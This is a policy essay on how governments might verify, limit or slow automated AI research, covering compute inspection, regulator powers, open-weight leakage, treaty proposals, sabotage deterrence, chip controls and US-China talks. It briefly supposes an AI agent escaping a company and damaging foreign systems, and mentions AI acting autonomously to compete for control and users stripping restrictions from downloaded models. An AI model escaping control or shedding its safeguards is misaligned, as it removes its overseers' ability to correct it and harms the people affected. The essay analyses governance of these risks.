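Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and compare the total with purchase and electricity records. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One approach is to copy small samples of the data moving between machines, at times and places the company can't predict. The company then has to show which logged job produced each sample, and a trusted computer can repeat part of that job to see whether the results match. Researchers expect this to work for running finished models before it works for training new ones.

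Another proposal is to attach tamper-resistant, open-source hardware to the chips so that a company could prove certain facts about a job without revealing its data or code. If this worked, inspectors would learn fewer trade secrets than an auditor with access to the full log. But they would still be installing the hardware next to the company's most valuable systems, and a flaw in it could give attackers access to those systems.

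These systems are at an early stage. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers a first, high-level design and invites readers to find faults in it "on the drawing board" before anyone tests it in a laboratory. IFP's recommendations also suggest how much is missing. It wants CAISI to lead a consortium with industry that would:

- build prototypes and set up test hardware for companies, officials and non-profits to use;
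- run prize competitions for better verification methods;
- coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre.

IFP would also fund research through the government science agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation, and have intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without a company's cooperation.

Even perfect hardware checks could not determine how to label the two borderline jobs. They could prove that the safety team trained a cheating detector with a certain number of chips, but not whether another team would later use the detector to improve a model. Hardware checks are most useful for finding jobs that a company left out of its log, and people who understand the research would still have to label the jobs. A company could also move work to unregistered chips, so inspectors would need a reliable count of chips before they could rely on the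 samples.

An honest company might have to slow its network, repeat some calculations or let inspectors into its data centres. The burden is hard to estimate before anyone has built a full-size system.

### Staff, powers and speed

A regulator of automated research would need to demand records, question staff, inspect data centres and order a temporary stop. Existing bodies have only some of these powers:

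| Body | Access to records | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | What Anthropic agrees to show | Can publish conclusions |
| CAISI | What companies agree to share | Can test models and give advice |
| California | Risk summaries and incident reports | Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| EU's AI Office | Can request documents and evaluate general-purpose models | European Commission can restrict a model's sale or fine its developer |

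The EU has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, which could prevent officials from using these powers when they would matter most.

The US Congress could get more information without a new law. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that it subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted evidence, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena would work for a single investigation, but checking a cap or a waiting period requires regular access. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and companies directly. Even then, CAISI would depend on companies' cooperation unless Congress also gave it powers to inspect them.

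Embedded evaluation alone would require a staff that is small by government standards but large for this field. Placing six people at each of the five developers that Epoch AI tracks would take 30 people, almost as many as METR employs. A regulator would also need accountants, security specialists and engineers who could read training code, and it would have to compete for them with the companies it supervised.

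The regulator would also need computing power, because people could not read the logs of tens of thousands of agents unaided. OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents each run up costs of $23,000 a day. At that rate, $84 million would pay for only ten such users for a year, leaving nothing for salaries.

Reviews also have to arrive in time to affect the research. On 5 November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models of 15 July, 113 days earlier, might already have crossed the company's threshold for automated research. If Amodei's longest initial waiting period of 90 days had begun on 15 July, it would have ended more than three weeks before the review appeared. To act within a waiting period, a regulator would need to receive the compute log continuously and have the power to extend the wait while it investigated a discrepancy.

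## Would the rule work if rivals and open-weight models fall outside it?

A US law on automated research would bind companies in the United States, but not a laboratory in Beijing or someone abroad who has downloaded an open-weight model. The restricted work could continue where the law does not apply, a problem economists call leakage. How much this matters depends on how far behind the other developers are and what else holds them back.

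### The gap in late 2026

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI calculated this from its Capabilities Index, using models released up to about May. The average gap on the index was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap has not changed much.

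The gap between open and closed models looks longer on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* compared the two on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were about four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, which may explain some of the difference. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the usual gap at 6 to 18 months.

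The gap between US and Chinese companies could be larger or smaller than these figures. US companies have unreleased models that may be further ahead, and some Chinese companies do not publish the weights of their best models. General benchmarks are also weak evidence of who is ahead in automating research.

### How long one country could slow down alone

Suppose US companies lead by four months and give up one month of progress. If Chinese companies carry on as before, the lead shrinks to three months. But Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal.

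Let d be the progress, in months, that Chinese companies lose for each month that US companies give up. Then:

longest delay before the lead is gone = lead ÷ (1 − d)

| Chinese progress lost per US month given up | With a 4-month lead | With a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 9 months |
| A quarter of a month | 5.3 months | 12 months |
| Half a month | 8 months | 18 months |
| Two-thirds of a month | 12 months | 27 months |

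A partial slowdown does not change these totals. A US company working at half speed would keep its lead for twice as long as one that stopped, but it would have given up the same amount of progress by the time rivals caught up.

Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait, which Lifland expects to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, would fit within even the shortest lead in the table. The AI Futures Project's 15% cap on research compute is estimated to cause a delay of about a year, which would not fit within a four-month lead unless China were delayed by at least two-thirds of a month for each month of US delay. Nobody has measured this ratio, d. The calculation also ignores the possibility that automated research would have widened the American lead, in which case the US would give up more by slowing down.

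Amodei's wait could also help foreign competitors if they can buy access to the new model while the company's own researchers are waiting. To prevent this, the company would have to restrict what customers do with the model or delay its release.

### After the download

A use rule applies to what people do, so it would still cover a US company that ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own chips to automate AI research. An inspector could find that work in the company's compute log. The rule would do little to stop people the regulator cannot inspect.

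The maker of a closed model can watch how customers use it and close the account of anyone who breaks the rules. Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs no account, and the maker receives no record of how the copy is used. The user can also retrain the model to remove its restrictions. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that experts have warned about such unauthorised modification and about people passing on the modified models.

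Lawmakers could ban the release of weights for any model that passes a test of AI research skill, but a US ban would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing. It would also keep the banned weights from security teams. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect them, change them and use them for defence.

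A group that has the weights would still need many chips to do frontier research. With 100 H200s running nonstop at top speed, it would take about 19 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. It would need more chips to run research agents and test the agents' ideas. This limit weakens over time, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. If that compute halves every eight months, matching the same model 19 months later would take less than a fifth as much.

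Data is another limit. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A group that has only downloaded a model lacks this feedback. The group would also need skilled researchers, since the models in Epoch AI's experiment could not match a recent human training method on their own. These limits would hold back a hobbyist far more than a large Chinese company, which has its own chips, customers and researchers.

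### Slowing at home while keeping the lead

Amodei wants the United States to slow down without letting China overtake it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance, and the United States would keep its export controls during talks with China. In the November essay, he argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

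IFP would try to lengthen the US lead to give the country more time and leverage to manage automated research. It recommends tightening controls on chip-making machines, closing gaps in chip controls, and tracking where US chips are sold. It wants several agencies and Congress to help companies stop foreign competitors from distilling their models. It also wants the government to develop security guidelines for model weights, test them in a government facility, and make sure the country can build enough power stations and data centres.

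Lifland objects that this approach cannot provide enough time. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the US lead over China is far shorter. The benchmark gaps support his claim about the lead. His claim that safety needs many years is much less certain, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the goal of staying ahead of China. He agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard finds it unclear how a small advantage in models would become military domination, since factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why we should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

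### An international agreement

The AI Futures Project would use the American lead to seek a deal. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown in both countries. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, US companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China.

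The main risk is that the pause uses up the lead before the talks succeed. If the lead is four months and the pause does not slow Chinese progress, negotiators would have four months to reach an agreement. They could start talks before the pause, but then the pause could not serve as the opening signal.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence until people can build it safely, has published a detailed draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at top speed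 would take about a year to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden group of chips could not exceed the training limit quickly.

MIRI's draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers build stronger models without exceeding the compute limit. The restrictions cover:

- more efficient ways to train and run advanced models;
- ways to train across many separate sites or on ordinary consumer hardware;
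- better AI chips.

An international body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in related fields and punished violations. International inspectors could interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations, and whistleblowers would have protection.

These provisions apply whether people or agents do the research, so nobody would have to measure how automated it was. But officials would have to decide which research was dangerous. That could be difficult because if a hospital found a cheaper way to train an X-ray model, the same method might work for other models too.

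Verification is the hardest part. Inspectors can look for a data centre's building and large power supply, but two researchers can work out a better training method on a whiteboard, and inspectors would depend heavily on people reporting it. MIRI also acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that new methods could make it less effective.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

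*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that rivals will not trust each other. It argues that a country close to fully automating AI research could gain a decisive advantage, and that its rivals would sabotage the project rather than wait. A rival might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs. If those failed, it could attack the power supply or bomb the data centre.

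They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every country expects sabotage, none has much to gain from racing to full automation. This deterrent does not depend on signed agreements or inspectors.

But a rival has to know when to act. A nuclear missile launch is visible, while a company can hand over its research to agents gradually, on chips it already owns. A foreign intelligence agency would probably know less than METR did at Anthropic, and even METR could give only a wide range for the speedup. The agency's government might attack a data centre that was serving ordinary customers, or learn of the automation too late. Either country might also doubt that the other would risk a war over a research project.

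Clear communication could make a mistake less dangerous. If an AI agent escaped from a US company and damaged Chinese systems, for example, the US government would want to explain quickly that this was an accident.

### Why all three answers need chip controls

Chips matter more as research becomes more automated. Under the Greenblatt formula, a US company with ten times as many chips as a Chinese competitor and equally good staff would do software research about 2.8 times as fast (10^0.45) if people did the work. If agents did all of the research, the chips would also determine how much labour each company has, and the advantage would rise to ten times.

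A large enough advantage in chips would let the US company slow down and stay ahead. Suppose both companies use 66% of their computing power to make models more capable, and the US company then obeys a 15% cap:

remaining advantage = 10 × 15 ÷ 66 ≈ 2.3

The US company would still have 2.3 times as much computing power for this research as its competitor. It needs at least 4.4 times as many chips as the competitor to obey the cap without falling behind in research compute, so starting with only four times as many would leave it slightly behind. A plan to slow down at home therefore depends on export controls to preserve the US lead in chips.

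An international agreement needs control over chips for a different reason. Inspectors would have to count chips and find out what they were being used for, because they cannot count ideas. MIRI's limits would fail if a member could buy or make chips in secret. Deterrence also depends on chips being scarce, because sabotage achieves little if the victim can replace its chips within weeks. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends tracking chips too, mainly to keep them away from terrorists and hostile states.

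China appears to be much further behind in chips than in models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence, because they were trying to develop their own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying they are "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending his government's policy, so this is not independent evidence. The low orders could also be a warning, since export controls give China a strong reason to build a chip industry that other countries cannot restrict.

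### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China began with incident reporting. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes the system as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out export controls on chips.

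During President Xi Jinping's state visit later that week, the two countries agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both from the Chinese side.

Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China also expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reports. The US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting, so the controls did not prevent this much cooperation. A treaty to slow AI would require far more of China, which might want the controls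 relaxed in return.

None of these steps limits automated research. An incident channel helps after something has gone wrong, but a company could automate all of its research without causing an incident. IFP wants the United States to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify them.

Chinese officials have criticized calls to slow down. Two days after Amodei's September essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Two weeks later, Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental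 dialogue* (2026). Neither statement addressed AI that does AI research.

The Chinese government has recognised a related danger. Its 2024 AI safety framework, expanded in 2025, warns that AI could act autonomously and compete with people for control. Officials are now writing more specific rules for AI agents, including some to keep decisions with the user. Some Chinese scientists have gone further, including Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who signed the 2024 Beijing statement, which set a red line against AI improving itself without human approval. This is a better basis for talks than the foreign ministry's remarks suggest, but the government has not endorsed that red line as policy.

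The United States and China have also each suspected that a slowdown would help the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media accused Amodei of trying to help the United States.

### Objections at home

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself, for instance by making them too expensive for new competitors to follow. The charge has some basis. Anthropic already hosts outside evaluators and publishes risk reports, so a law requiring both would add less to its costs than to those of a company starting from nothing. Export controls and action against distillation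 would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

The charge applies less well to the waiting period, because it mainly restricts companies that keep producing much better models, including Anthropic. Limits also have supporters with no models to sell, such as the AI Futures Project, which wants much stricter rules than Amodei does. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of capture by choosing the evaluators themselves and applying the same published tests to every company. Amodei says that any government decision to block a model should follow a well-defined process, to avoid arbitrary or secret judgements.

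Others doubt that any slowdown will happen, whatever its merits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and companies have large investments to recover. So far no law requires a waiting period, and the only one in effect is Anthropic's voluntary one. Lifland and colleagues reply that the obstacle is political. They think the government could impose a temporary halt with almost no preparation, for example by ordering companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.

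The effect on smaller developers depends on the form of the rule. Suppose a start-up has 1,000 chips and no customers yet, and uses 900 chips for research. A 15% cap would limit it to 150 for research, and it would have no customers to serve with the other 850. A company with a million chips could use 150,000 for research and earn money from the rest. A waiting period would be easier on the start-up, which could keep using older models and would rarely train a frontier model itself.

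Lawmakers could exempt small developers, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending threshold would. Some restricted research would then continue inside the country, because researchers could move from a restricted company to an exempt one. They would still need chips, so a regulator could watch for start-ups that suddenly rented many of them.
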